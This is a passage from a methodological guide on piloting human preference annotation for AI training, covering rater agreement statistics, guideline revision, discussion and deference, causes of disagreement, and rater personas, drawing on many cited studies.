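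Guidelines often have such gaps. *Thomson* (2026), a report on model training that includes advice on working with expert raters, cites an analysis of guidelines from major venues in language-technology research, which found that 77% had at least one of eight recurring flaws, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and unaddressed edge cases. The report recommends checking a draft against the list of flaws, by hand and then with a language model, before any rater sees it. That leaves the pilot for problems that only appear in use.

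### The pilot cycle

A pilot starts with a sample of the pairs that raters will later judge. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 items to find ambiguities and missing rules. A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often raters will disagree. Developers can add difficult pairs by hand, but they should measure agreement on those pairs separately because including them will lower the overall figure.

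Each rater labels every pair alone and writes a short reason. Raters don't discuss their labels until everyone has finished, and the developer keeps a copy of these first labels.

The developer then measures agreement separately for each question that raters answer, because an average can hide low agreement on one of them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two raters judged 120 conversations in which AI agents handled requests from airline and retail customers. The raters agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had done the task correctly, 75% on whether it had been right to change the customer's records or leave them alone, and only 65% on whether it had followed company policy. The average of the three was 75%.

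Next, the raters discuss the items they disagreed on. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) suggests asking whether a disagreement comes from the design of the task, from mistakes or ambiguities in the guidelines, or from personal judgments that no clarification will change. After this discussion in Im's project, an agent that broke a policy counted as compliant if it corrected its error before the conversation ended.

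Decisions like this have to go into the written guidelines. For *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five sessions, met with a moderator and agreed on how to read the unclear parts of the rubric. Their decisions were recorded only in informal notes, and the rubric's score descriptions were left unchanged. That may be enough for three people who attended the same meeting, but a fourth rater who joined later would start from the same unclear text. Developers can also go too far and write a rule for every disagreement. Kraus and Kroll warn that rigid rules can keep raters from using their ordinary understanding of the world.

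The raters then label fresh pairs under the revised guidelines, and the developer decides whether to stop. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) advises that two rounds are usually enough and recommends a kappa of at least 0.8. That target is too high for much preference annotation. Lv and colleagues' experts, for example, reached little more than half of it. A team that insists on 0.8 may reach it with rules that are easy to apply but don't capture what the team wants to measure. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who concentrated on high agreement when classifying television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

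Repeating rounds until the score passes a target is also risky, because scores on small samples vary by chance and one will eventually be high enough. Im avoided this by deciding in advance to hold one meeting and then collect one new round of labels on the policy question, whatever the result.

A low rate of total disagreement is also not a good reason to stop running pilot rounds. An ambiguous sentence in the guidelines usually has two readings, so it would split five raters three to two and rarely produce five different answers. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* argues that unclear guidelines did not cause most of its remaining disagreements, because five raters gave five different labels to only about 1% of items. But that rate would be low even if the guidelines were unclear.

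### Two recent protocols

*SafeTutors*, the test of AI tutors, put every rater through a calibration phase. Raters read guidelines that defined 11 categories of risk, such as a tutor doing the student's thinking. For each category, they studied one clearly safe example, one clearly unsafe example and one borderline example, each with an explanation. Undergraduate and doctoral raters then labelled 30 trial items alone, and crowd raters labelled 15. Each group discussed its disagreements afterwards. The crowd raters did this through a shared document in which a moderator replied. Raters had to match at least 80% of the gold labels on the trial items to go on to the main task.

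In the main task, Fleiss' kappa was 0.82 among the undergraduates, who checked whether students' questions were scientifically sound and realistic. It was 0.74 among the doctoral students, who judged whether each example showed the risk it was supposed to show, and 0.69 among the crowd raters, who did a simpler version of the same task. The crowd raters had a shorter pilot but also less expertise, so the shorter pilot may not explain their lower agreement. All three figures were measured after calibration, so they can't show how much agreement the pilot added.

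The pass mark makes this pilot partly an entry test, and a lenient one for any single category. The 30 items cover 11 categories, so each category averages fewer than three. A rater could misunderstand two categories with three items each, get all six wrong and still pass with 24 out of 30. The developer has to look at which items raters missed, as well as how many, to learn anything about the guidelines.

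Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, used a smaller calibration set in their study of how often chatbots answer requests for advice with comfort instead of practical help. They did the main rating themselves, scoring ten shared responses for calibration and then all 4,134 responses in the benchmark. They used three scales from 0 to 3 and discussed scores that differed by two points or more. One scale measures how far reassurance has displaced useful content. A rater who is unsure imagines deleting every purely supportive sentence and judges what is left.

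Their guidelines include worked examples based on edge cases and on responses that had caused trouble in calibration. In one, a user has had chest pain for three days that gets worse when lying down. A reply that only advises seeing a doctor scores 1 out of 3 for advancing the user's goal, because it ignores the detail about lying down.

Across the full benchmark, the two authors' weighted kappa was 0.91 for how well a response advanced the user's goal, 0.91 for how well it handled real-world constraints, and 0.76 for displacement. Ariel and Laban warn that people who develop a rubric together agree "almost by construction", so they recruited two outside raters, who scored 191 of the responses and reached 0.89, 0.89 and 0.79. These figures are better evidence that the written rubric conveys the standard, because the outside raters had no part in developing it.

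Some of the agreement may come from the rule that raters who can't decide between two adjacent scores must choose the lower one. Two raters with the same doubt will then give the same score, where they might otherwise have guessed differently. The rule makes scores more consistent but doesn't help raters judge the response.

### What a small pilot can establish

If a rater matches 24 of 30 gold labels, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run match rate is about 63% to 90%. With a pass mark of 24, a rater whose true rate is 70% will pass about 16% of the time, and one whose true rate is 85% will fail about 15% of the time. With 15 items and a pass mark of 12, those chances rise to 30% and 18%. Retakes weaken the test further, since a rater with a true rate of 70% who gets three attempts, each with 30 fresh items, will pass at least once about 41% of the time.

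Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a pilot has worked. If two raters agree on 60% of 30 pairs in one round and 70% of 30 fresh pairs in the next, the ten-point gain has a standard error of about 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 350 pairs in each round.

Small pilots are much better at exposing faults in the guidelines. The table gives the chance that the sample includes at least one pair affected by a particular gap in the guidelines.

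| Share of all pairs that the gap affects | 10 pairs | 30 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% |

The developer will notice the gap only if raters also disagree about the pair, so it helps to have several raters label each one. If half of raters would read a rule one way and half the other, two raters will differ 50% of the time, but a group of five will include both readings about 94% of the time. A pilot with 30 pairs and five raters can therefore find most of the common gaps, though it measures agreement only roughly.

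### Agreement before and after

In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024), crowd raters compared two responses to a concern about vaccines and chose the one that made better use of an opinion the reader held. They agreed on 57.3% of labels in the first round and 73.2% in the second, which used new responses.

Little of this gain can be credited to the guidelines, because the researchers made several other changes between rounds. They invited back only the top 8% of raters, judged by their scores on the tutorial examples, and this selection alone could explain much of the gain. They also raised pay from about $15–20 an hour to $25–30, offered $100 bonuses to the best raters, gave regular feedback and used larger models to write some of the responses.

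In the first round, Stureborg and colleagues randomly assigned raters either to choose between two responses or to score single responses from 1 to 5. Agreement was 57.3% for direct choices and 44.2% for scores, partly because the scores produced more ties. This comparison is much fairer than one between successive rounds because assignment was random and both versions ran at the same time. The researchers used direct choices from then on.

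Other before-and-after figures come from related tasks. Two raters assessed school science lessons for *SciEval* (2026). In *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), raters classified messages from group discussions of chess puzzles. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), raters revised their own or another rater's answers on several tasks, including one using film reviews.

| Source | Before | After | Items behind the second figure |
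|---|---|---|---|
| Stureborg and colleagues | 57.3% | 73.2% | New responses, selected raters |
| Im, policy question | 65.0% (kappa 0.317) | 74.2% (kappa 0.306) | The same 120 conversations |
| *SciEval* | 60.6% | 89.7% | The same 29 lessons |
| Zhu and colleagues | kappa 0.494 | kappa 0.884 | The same 34 messages, after raters saw the answers |
| *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, film reviews | alpha 0.819 | alpha 0.892 | The same items, on a second pass |

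The two largest gains in the table come from raters who re-scored items they had already worked through. Memory explains part of such gains. Two raters who argue about the bread question and settle on A will both pick A next time, but that doesn't show how they would judge a short answer that gets one step wrong in removing a wine stain. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers also agreed far more often on comparisons they had already discussed.

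Re-scoring only the disputed pairs would inflate agreement even if raters learned and remembered nothing. For example, two raters who share a standard but record each choice correctly only 80% of the time will agree on 68% of pairs. If they re-label the other 32%, they will agree on 68% of those too, raising total agreement to 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.68, or about 90%. Re-labelling every pair removes this effect, because the raters will now disagree on some pairs they agreed on the first time.

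Zhu and colleagues caution that their kappa of 0.884 shows how raters responded to the answers, not how reliable they were on their own. The researchers later collected a second set of labels for 12 other dialogues, and kappa between the two sets averaged 0.75. It was 0.923 on whether a message sounded unsure, which raters could tell from words such as "maybe", but 0.610 on whether a similar message from an AI helper would be useful, the question closest to a preference. These later figures measure agreement between raters, so they are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, which measured agreement with reference labels.

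A gain in raw agreement can also mislead when one answer becomes more common, as Im's figures show. Both raters re-labelled all 120 conversations after their meeting, and agreement rose by nine points while kappa fell slightly. Under the new rule, each rater answered "yes" at least 69% of the time. The two kappas imply that chance agreement rose from about 49% to about 63%, enough to cancel the gain. Im also reports that Gwet's AC1, which corrects less for chance than kappa does when one answer dominates, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. The new rule probably left the raters with fewer violations to disagree about, without making them much better at spotting the same ones. They still disagreed on at least one of the three questions in 62 of the 120 conversations, and had to settle those disagreements afterwards.

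Better evidence comes from items the raters have not seen before. In *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), two medical students rated how accurately AI-written summaries described the patients, treatments, comparison treatments and outcomes in medical trials. Agreement on the first 30 summaries was low. The researchers rewrote the instructions, and the students re-rated those summaries and rated 30 more. They still often differed about patients and outcomes, so they discussed their major disagreements, independently re-rated the earlier summaries and then rated 15 new ones.

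Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 across the four elements on the 15 new summaries, compared with 0.47 to 0.63 on all 75. The researchers conclude that the discussion worked. The higher agreement on the new summaries gives this some support, because raters could not rely on memory for them. But with only 15 summaries, one changed answer moves kappa by more than 0.08, and the new summaries may have been easier.

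*Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) gives some reason to think that better guidelines, not just practice, raise agreement. Two of its authors labelled three successive batches of learners' errors. Agreement rose most notably on which words to highlight for a comment, and the researchers had rewritten that part of the guidelines after the first batch. Practice alone should have improved agreement on the other labels about as much.

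None of these before-and-after comparisons has a control group of raters who skipped the discussion or the new guidelines. The gain in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* suggests that a second look can raise agreement without group discussion. Agreement can also rise because the group of raters has changed. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a study of chatbot conversations that ran four pilot rounds, cautions that agreement may have risen in the second round because more of the raters had a graduate education.

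Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, also changed their panel. Seven reviewers with clinical training rated chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support, once before a calibration workshop and once after. The researchers then dropped one reviewer for quality reasons, and the remaining six matched the experts' labels 78.8% of the time, with near misses counted as matches on six of the 20 questions. Dropping a weak reviewer raises the average even if nobody learns anything from the workshop.

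Their accounts show that preparation (writing the manual, calibrating the experts, training the reviewers and running the workshops) took 55 of the project's 218 hours of human work and $4,000 of its $10,528.

A developer could measure the effect of a pilot by randomly assigning raters to three groups. The first would discuss its disagreements and receive the revised guidelines, the second would receive the revised guidelines without the discussion, and the third would spend the same time labelling under the old ones. All three would then judge the same new pairs. The second group matters most for large projects, where hundreds of later raters will read the guidelines without attending a meeting. Without such an experiment, a developer can reasonably expect a pilot to raise agreement where the guidelines had a gap, but by less than the re-scoring figures suggest.

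### Deference in discussion

Discussion can raise agreement because raters give each other good reasons, or because hesitant raters give way to confident ones. In the second case, the group adopts one member's reading of the guidelines, and the agreement score looks just as good.

Zhu and colleagues' chess data show how often discussion helps, because a chess engine can rank the moves. People in 107 groups chose moves alone, discussed three puzzles and then chose again. The best move scored 1, the second best 1/2, the third best 1/3 and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552, but the group's score rose in only 157 of the 321 discussions. It stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114.

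The researchers also examined 487 cases in which someone initially disagreed with the group's most active speaker. The odds of switching to that speaker's move were 3.8 times as high when the move was the best one. The odds were also higher when the speaker gave more reasoning, but the speaker's share of the talk made no clear difference. In a separate analysis of the most popular first choices, the amount of reasoning again predicted who would switch, but how much people talked and how firmly they expressed their views did not.

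This is some reassurance that people follow reasons more than confidence, but the results are correlations, and chess is a favourable case because a player can show that a move loses a knight. Raters who disagree about style, such as whether an answer about bread is too long, can't demonstrate their point in the same way, so they may have little to go on except how sure the others sound.

Independent labelling is the main protection. Labels made before the meeting record what each rater thought, and Im kept them separate from the final labels. After the meeting, raters should label alone again, as they did in Im's study and Joseph and colleagues', so that anyone who gave way during the discussion can return to their own judgement. New pairs are better still, because raters have no agreed answer to repeat.

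A moderator can also ask for the minority's reasons before the group decides. Zhu and colleagues' guidelines class "We seem split between 2 and 4; can someone explain 4?" as helpful and "Let's just submit 4; no need to discuss" as harmful. Raters should also be free to leave a case unresolved. Im allowed this, but the raters resolved all 80 of their remaining disagreements. They may have been persuaded by the evidence every time, or someone may sometimes have given way.

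If the developer wants raters' own opinions, the discussion should not cover which response is better. If raters are applying a written standard, gold items that were not discussed can help show whether they were persuaded or only deferred. Suppose three of four raters move towards the fourth on most of the disputed pairs. If the fourth had understood the standard better, the other three should now match the gold answers more often. If the fourth was only more insistent, the three will agree with each other more often but match the gold answers no more than before.

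## Finding the causes of disagreement in a pilot

A developer can find out why raters disagreed in a pilot by comparing their choices item by item. The agreement score alone doesn't show the cause, since a kappa of 0.4 can come from one careless rater, a gap in the guidelines or a real difference in what people want. Each of these leaves a different pattern in the labels. The right fix depends on the cause, because rewriting the guidelines won't help a rater who skims, and retraining won't change what a careful rater likes.

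### Three patterns in the labels

Suppose five raters judge six pairs of responses:

| Prompt | Response A | Response B | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the capital of Australia | Canberra | Sydney | A | A | A | A | B |
| 2. Translate a paragraph | Leaves out half of it | Translates all of it | B | B | B | B | A |
| 3. Descale a kettle | Long and accurate | Short, with a small error | A | B | B | A | A |
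| 4. Repot a cactus | Short, with a small error | Long and accurate | B | A | A | B | A |
| 5. Cope with a death | Offers a prayer | Suggests talking to friends | A | B | A | B | B |
| 6. Write to a grieving friend | Secular message | Religious message | B | A | B | A | B |

Four raters agree on the Australia and translation items, and Ed differs from them on both. A rater who disagrees with everyone else on clear items has usually been careless. Ed's other choices fit this explanation, because he picks the accurate response for the kettle but the faulty one for the cactus.

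Ed's agreement scores are less revealing. He agrees with each of the others on only two of the six items, but Ana and Ben also agree with each other on only two. The stronger sign of a problem is that Ed is the only dissenter on two items. Two items are too few to establish that he is rating badly, so the developer should test him on more clear pairs. The developer should also read Ed's reasons before retraining him, because a lone dissenter is sometimes the only person who noticed the mistake.

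The kettle and cactus items both require a choice between a long, accurate answer and a short one with a small error. Ana and Dev pick the accurate answer both times, and Ben and Carla pick the short one. When careful raters repeatedly disagree on one kind of item, the guidelines probably lack a rule for deciding it.

The two items about grief also split the careful raters two against two, but the pairs are different. Ana and Carla choose the religious reply, and Ben and Dev choose the secular one. This could be chance. If four raters split evenly but at random on each item, the same two will choose the religious reply on both of two items one time in six, and on all of four items one time in 216.

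The table doesn't show whether the disagreement about the grief items is of a different kind from the disagreements about the kettle and the cactus. To find out, the developer clarifies the guidelines and gives the raters new pairs. Suppose the new guidelines say that an error outweighs a gain in clarity if it could spoil the user's result, and that replies about grief should comfort the person who asked. Ben and Carla now choose the accurate answers. Ana and Carla still choose the religious replies, because those are the ones they find comforting. When raters stay split in the same way after the guidelines are clarified, it is a sign that they really differ.

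A strict enough rule, such as one to prefer secular replies, would have hidden that split without changing anyone's opinion. So the developer should also ask each rater which reply they would rather have received. If Ben says he hadn't realised how much accuracy was supposed to count, the disagreement came from unclear guidelines. If he says he will follow the rule but would still rather have the short answer, the rule is hiding a difference in taste.

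### What divides raters in large datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two public datasets that had previously been released only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper took the difference between a rater's scores for two responses as that rater's preference.

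A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In about 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was strongly preferred by at least one rater.

The researchers developed ten categories of cause, in four classes, from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

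| Class | Cause | MultiPref | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | The responses interpret the task differently | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
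| Refusals | One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

The table gives less support than it seems to for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' mistakes. Its categories describe how the responses differ, and none covers careless reading. If a rater skims a long answer and a short one, the resulting split will also look like a dispute about length. The researchers also coded only pairs that divided raters. Length differences are common in pairs that everyone agrees on too, so the 38% doesn't show how often a difference in length leads to a split. The categories are still a good checklist for a pilot, because each one points to a question that the guidelines may have left open.

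The researchers then trained reward models on these datasets. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred response an average 79% chance of winning where raters agreed, 80% where they diverged, and 82% where they had strong preferences in both directions. Training on every individual label lowered the predictions to 67% for agreed pairs and 66% for diverging ones, though in principle it should have brought the diverging pairs closer to 50% than the agreed ones. Language models acting as judges named a winner about as often on agreed pairs (73.1%) as on diverging ones (73.8%).

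As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a pair of responses, they calculated

|μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B))

where λ is a constant tuned on separate data. A low value means that the averages are close compared with how widely opinions vary, so the pair is likely to divide people. Given one strongly divided pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, this score ranked them correctly 61.5% of the time. An ordinary reward model managed 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The new model predicted individual preferences just as accurately as the ordinary one. A success rate of 61.5% is useful for choosing which pairs to send to more raters, but it is too low to replace a pilot.

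Some later projects have tried to remove the conflict before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught reward models to rely on irrelevant cues, such as text format. Specifying what counted as preferable for each pair beforehand gave better results. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of doctoral students judged each item against its own written criterion. The team removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because raters could not reach a consensus. Raters therefore still disagreed a good deal even with a criterion for each item, though the 15% figure doesn't separate mistakes from differences in judgment.

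Another approach is to keep some disagreements and discard others. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and models the remaining variation. But it treats variation as genuine only when raters agree which response is better, for example when one calls the losing response "normal" and another calls it "bad". The camps on the grief items disagree about which response should win, so this definition doesn't cover their disagreement.

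### When the format causes the split

In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on disagreement among raters and sort the causes of disagreement into the material, the task and the raters. They add that these causes interact, so the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another.

Dsouza and Kovatchev ran the most direct test of this for preference annotation, in which raters both compared pairs and scored single responses. Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the pairwise choices when raters also marked how much better the preferred response was. The researchers counted cases where raters differed by three points or more as ambiguous, which made up 9.8% of the single scores and 13% of the choices.

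The two sets had an overlap of only about 0.25, but chance alone would produce about 0.11 to 0.15, so a few items were probably hard in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had pairs of language models label the same data. The items on which the models disagreed hardly overlapped with those on which people disagreed (below 0.07), but these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how current models behave.

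Random slips may explain some of the mismatch between forced choices and separate scores, but a developer still should not call a pair of responses ambiguous just because raters split on it in one pilot. If the split disappears when the same raters score the responses separately, the forced choice may have caused it. For example, a rater who gives two answers about bread a 4 each has no strong preference, but when forced to choose one, will appear to disagree with anyone who happened to choose the other.

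### Reasons, guidelines and repeated items

The cheapest way to find a cause is to ask. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, gave crowdworkers six possible reasons why others might disagree with them:

- People may define the category differently.
- The text lacks context.
- The evidence points both ways.
- Others could easily miss an important detail.
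- The case needs more expertise.
- The answer depends on personal taste.

A preference pilot could use nearly the same list. "Others could miss a detail" suggests carelessness, "people may define it differently" suggests a gap in the guidelines, and "personal taste" suggests a real difference between raters. The answers are only clues, because people are poor at predicting disagreement. When Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers whether others would agree with them, the workers' predictions had a balanced accuracy of 61% on a task with clear definitions, where guessing would give 50%. On a more subjective task, their predictions were no better than chance.

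Developers can also have raters record which guideline they applied. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, one pair of raters chose the guidelines that fitted each sentence without seeing the labels "subjective" and "objective". The researchers then converted the guidelines into labels. The two raters chose different guidelines for 115 of the 200 sentences, but 66 of those sentences still received matching labels, so an ordinary agreement score would have counted them as agreement.

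Hidden differences of this kind matter in preference annotation because they can cause disagreement on the next item. Two raters may both choose A on the bread question, one because B contains an error and the other because A goes into more depth. They will disagree once the error is gone. The method is slow, though. Raters took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for raters who only chose labels, so it suits a pilot better than the main collection. It also can't work in quite the same way for preferences, because raters have to see both responses and may choose one by instinct, then look for a guideline that justifies it.

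Showing raters an item twice helps separate unstable answers from stable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone rated identical chatbot exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 of these exchanges gave people nothing to have a preference about. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the raters seemed to have formed a view on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Only four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task.

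The researchers assigned these causes themselves and selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common each cause is. But they are a reason not to treat every changed answer as carelessness. An attentive rater may change their answer on a greeting because they don't care which response wins.

A repeat check also misses raters who consistently apply their own reading of the guidelines. In the table of five raters, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev would probably pass, and only Ed would fail.

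### Which disagreements discussion can settle

When raters' answers are stable but their reasons conflict, they can try to persuade each other. Schaekermann and colleagues used two tasks to test when this works. In one, Mechanical Turk workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. In the other, they were given written definitions and decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

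Workers first labelled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence. The researchers then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each case in two rounds of text chat under invented names. Afterwards each worker privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Some workers dropped out, which left 308 groups of two or three to analyse.

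Discussion made workers more accurate on the sentences that had a known answer. Workers who only reconsidered their labels did not measurably improve, whether or not they saw how others had voted, but these comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. When two people disagreed with a third, the discussion was about as likely to end with the majority's original label as to end with a different label or no agreement.

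The reasons workers gave for disagreeing helped predict which cases a group would resolve. If everyone in a group called a case a matter of taste, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did, other things being equal. The equivalent figure was a little under a quarter for both unclear definitions and contradictory evidence. The type of task made no significant difference, so disputes about a subjective topic may still be resolvable.

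These odds may exaggerate how well the reasons predict the outcome, because workers gave their reasons after the discussion. A group that had just failed to agree may have called the case subjective to explain the failure.

For a developer, "irresolvable" also covers two kinds of disagreement. If a group is stuck because nobody knows what counts as sarcasm, more discussion won't help, but the owner of the guidelines can settle the matter by writing a definition. If the group shares a definition and still disagrees, a ruling will make the labels match without resolving the disagreement. Even when a group does resolve a case, the answer can be wrong, and groups whose members thought that a case needed more expertise were less likely to resolve it correctly. For preference annotation, that would mean sending a dispute about yeast to a baker, even if the raters have reached a consensus.

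### Choosing between two content filters

Kraus and Kroll sort disagreement into noise, which the developer should reduce, and signal, which the developer should keep. They expect mostly noise in tasks such as counting how often a name appears, and more signal where people have to draw on their own beliefs. They applied this distinction to a technology company's choice between two filters for blocking unsuitable questions to a workplace chatbot.

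The two filters gave the same result on 87% of 7,795 questions from a public dataset that included controversial topics, but kappa was only 0.09 because both let most questions through. The stricter filter flagged 988 questions that the lenient one passed, while the reverse happened for only 23.

The researchers then took 50 of the questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and recruited people who resembled the chatbot's users. Participants answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether answering each question would require a personal opinion or a value judgment. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 among the 80 people who remained after the researchers excluded six for failing an attention check. The researchers kept the questions that divided participants and did not retrain anyone. They averaged the answers to each question, found that most averages leaned towards "yes", and chose the stricter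 filter.

The study shows how a developer can make a decision from labels with low agreement, but it provides weaker evidence that the disagreement was informative. Participants may have understood "value judgment" differently, and the study describes no repeated items or follow-up questions that would have revealed this. Averaging also hides the difference between a question that everyone answered "maybe" and one that split people between "yes" and "no".

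The choice of filter also depends on the assumption that people who think a question calls for a value judgment don't want the chatbot to answer it, but they might still want an answer. Asking users whether the chatbot should respond would have tested their preference more directly.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the pilot shows | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater differs on clear items and gives inconsistent answers | Carelessness or confusion | Retrain the rater |
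| Careful raters split on one kind of item and cite different guidelines | The guidelines are silent or ambiguous | Rewrite the rule |
| Raters cite the same guideline but apply it differently | They don't know where the rule stops | Add a gold item |
| Many raters see little difference, or change their own answers | The responses are about equally good | Permit ties |
| The same camps remain after clarification | A real difference | Keep the split |

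*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) offers some evidence that matching the remedy to the cause works better than treating every item alike. The method measures ambiguity and disagreement separately in a first round of judgments, then adds context or discussion depending on what each item needs. On the most uncertain tenth of items, this reduced ambiguity by 21.4% and disagreement by 22.2% when people rated word similarity. When they rated the toxicity of online comments, the reductions were 25.7% and 11.2%. In a simulation, applying the same remedy to every item reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other. These tasks were simpler than preference annotation, but a similar trade-off seems plausible there. For instance, having raters discuss a prompt that lacks context may only make them more attached to different guesses.

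Developers often need to add a new rule and a gold item together. If the guidelines don't mention small errors, raters will learn the answer to one pair from a gold item alone, but not why it applies to other pairs. If the rule already exists and raters disagree about what counts as a small error, two contrasting examples will probably help where more wording may not.

Allowing ties is useful when raters have no real basis for a choice. *Beyond the Binary* identifies two situations where people are likely to disagree: the prompt has several correct answers, or the two responses are paraphrases of each other. When the responses are paraphrases, a forced choice mostly records noise. But raters can also choose "no preference" to avoid a tiring comparison, so the developer should check whether some raters choose ties far more often than others.

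A tie is also a poor substitute for a split. Suppose ten raters all judge a religious and a secular reply about grief to be equally good, while another ten divide evenly between them. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each reply, each reply gets five votes from either group, and the usual reward model learns to score the two equally. Yet everyone in the first group would be content with either reply, while half of the second group would be disappointed whichever one the model gave.

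To preserve disagreement between raters, a project has to store each rater's label, not just the total, and use the labels in a way that keeps the difference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can lose this disagreement if they end by selecting a single target from several acceptable answers. A developer who will train on the majority label gains little from keeping the other labels, except a record of which subjects divided people. If the project applies a written standard, the designers can instead make a ruling and note that some raters disagreed with it.

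### The bread question with two causes mixed

Suppose eight raters judge the bread question in a pilot. Four choose A, the long and accurate answer, and four choose B, the short one that recommends hot water. No single rater is an outlier, so the guidelines may be at fault, but some raters may also prefer explanations while others prefer quick tips. One even split can't show how much each cause contributed.

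The developer can separate the possible causes by changing one feature at a time. In one new pair, both answers are short and differ only in whether they say "hot" or "warm". All eight raters choose "warm", so they know that hot water is a mistake. Their written reasons for the original pair also mention the mistake, so carelessness is unlikely, even though the mistake was less conspicuous there.

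In another new pair, A is unchanged and B says "warm". Two raters choose A and six choose B. Of the four raters who originally chose A, two did so because of B's error and switched once it was gone. The other two just prefer the long answer. The four who chose B both times noticed the error but thought it too small to matter.

The developer adds the rule that an error outweighs clarity if it could spoil the user's result, and says that answers should otherwise suit the question. The raters then judge new pairs about other household problems:

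| Choice | Before the new guidelines (long–short) | After, on new pairs (long–short) |
|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate, or short with a harmful error | 4–4 | 8–0 |
| Long and accurate, or short and accurate | 2–6 | 2–6 |

Raters now have a rule for how much errors count, and the developer can teach it to later raters with a gold item based on the original pair. They still disagree about length. If the project is meant to learn what people want, the developer should keep the two-to-six split. If it applies the designers' standard, the designers have to decide whether a long answer suits a short, casual question, and the pair with "warm" can become the gold item for that decision.

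All eight raters would now choose A in the original pair, two of them partly because it is long. That pair would no longer show the difference between the raters, so the pair with "warm" has to stay in the data.

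## Assigned personas: asking raters to judge as an expert or a casual user

At the end of the bread pilot, two raters still preferred the long answer and six the short one, even when both were accurate. They may disagree partly because "Why is my bread dense?" doesn't show who is asking. A rater who pictures a keen baker has a reason to favour the long answer, while one who pictures a beginner baking tonight has a reason to favour the short one. The developer can spare raters this guess by telling them which kind of user to judge as.

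### What a rater persona is

A rater persona is an assigned role, such as expert or casual user, that the rater adopts when judging responses. The rater reads a description of a person and picks the response that would suit that person, setting personal taste aside.

A rater who is assigned a persona may choose differently from a real member of the group. For the bread question, a rater playing a professional baker has only an idea of what bakers are like to go on, without a baker's years of knowledge.

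Stating the audience in the guidelines is similar to assigning a persona. But a guideline such as "most users are beginners, so prefer plain steps" gives the rater a rule, while a persona describes the beginner and leaves the rater to work out what that person would want. The more preferences the persona spells out, the more it works like a guideline.

Developers also give personas to language models, either to change the responses or to replace the human rater. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), human raters scored pairs of responses against a checklist without knowing which response came from the model with a persona. Their kappa on individual checklist items was 0.619, which measures agreement among raters who had no assigned persona.

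In Coyne's terms, raters who judge as a casual user extend the designers' judgment if the designers invented that user, and provide evidence if the user's description comes from a survey of real users.

### Two personas for the bread question

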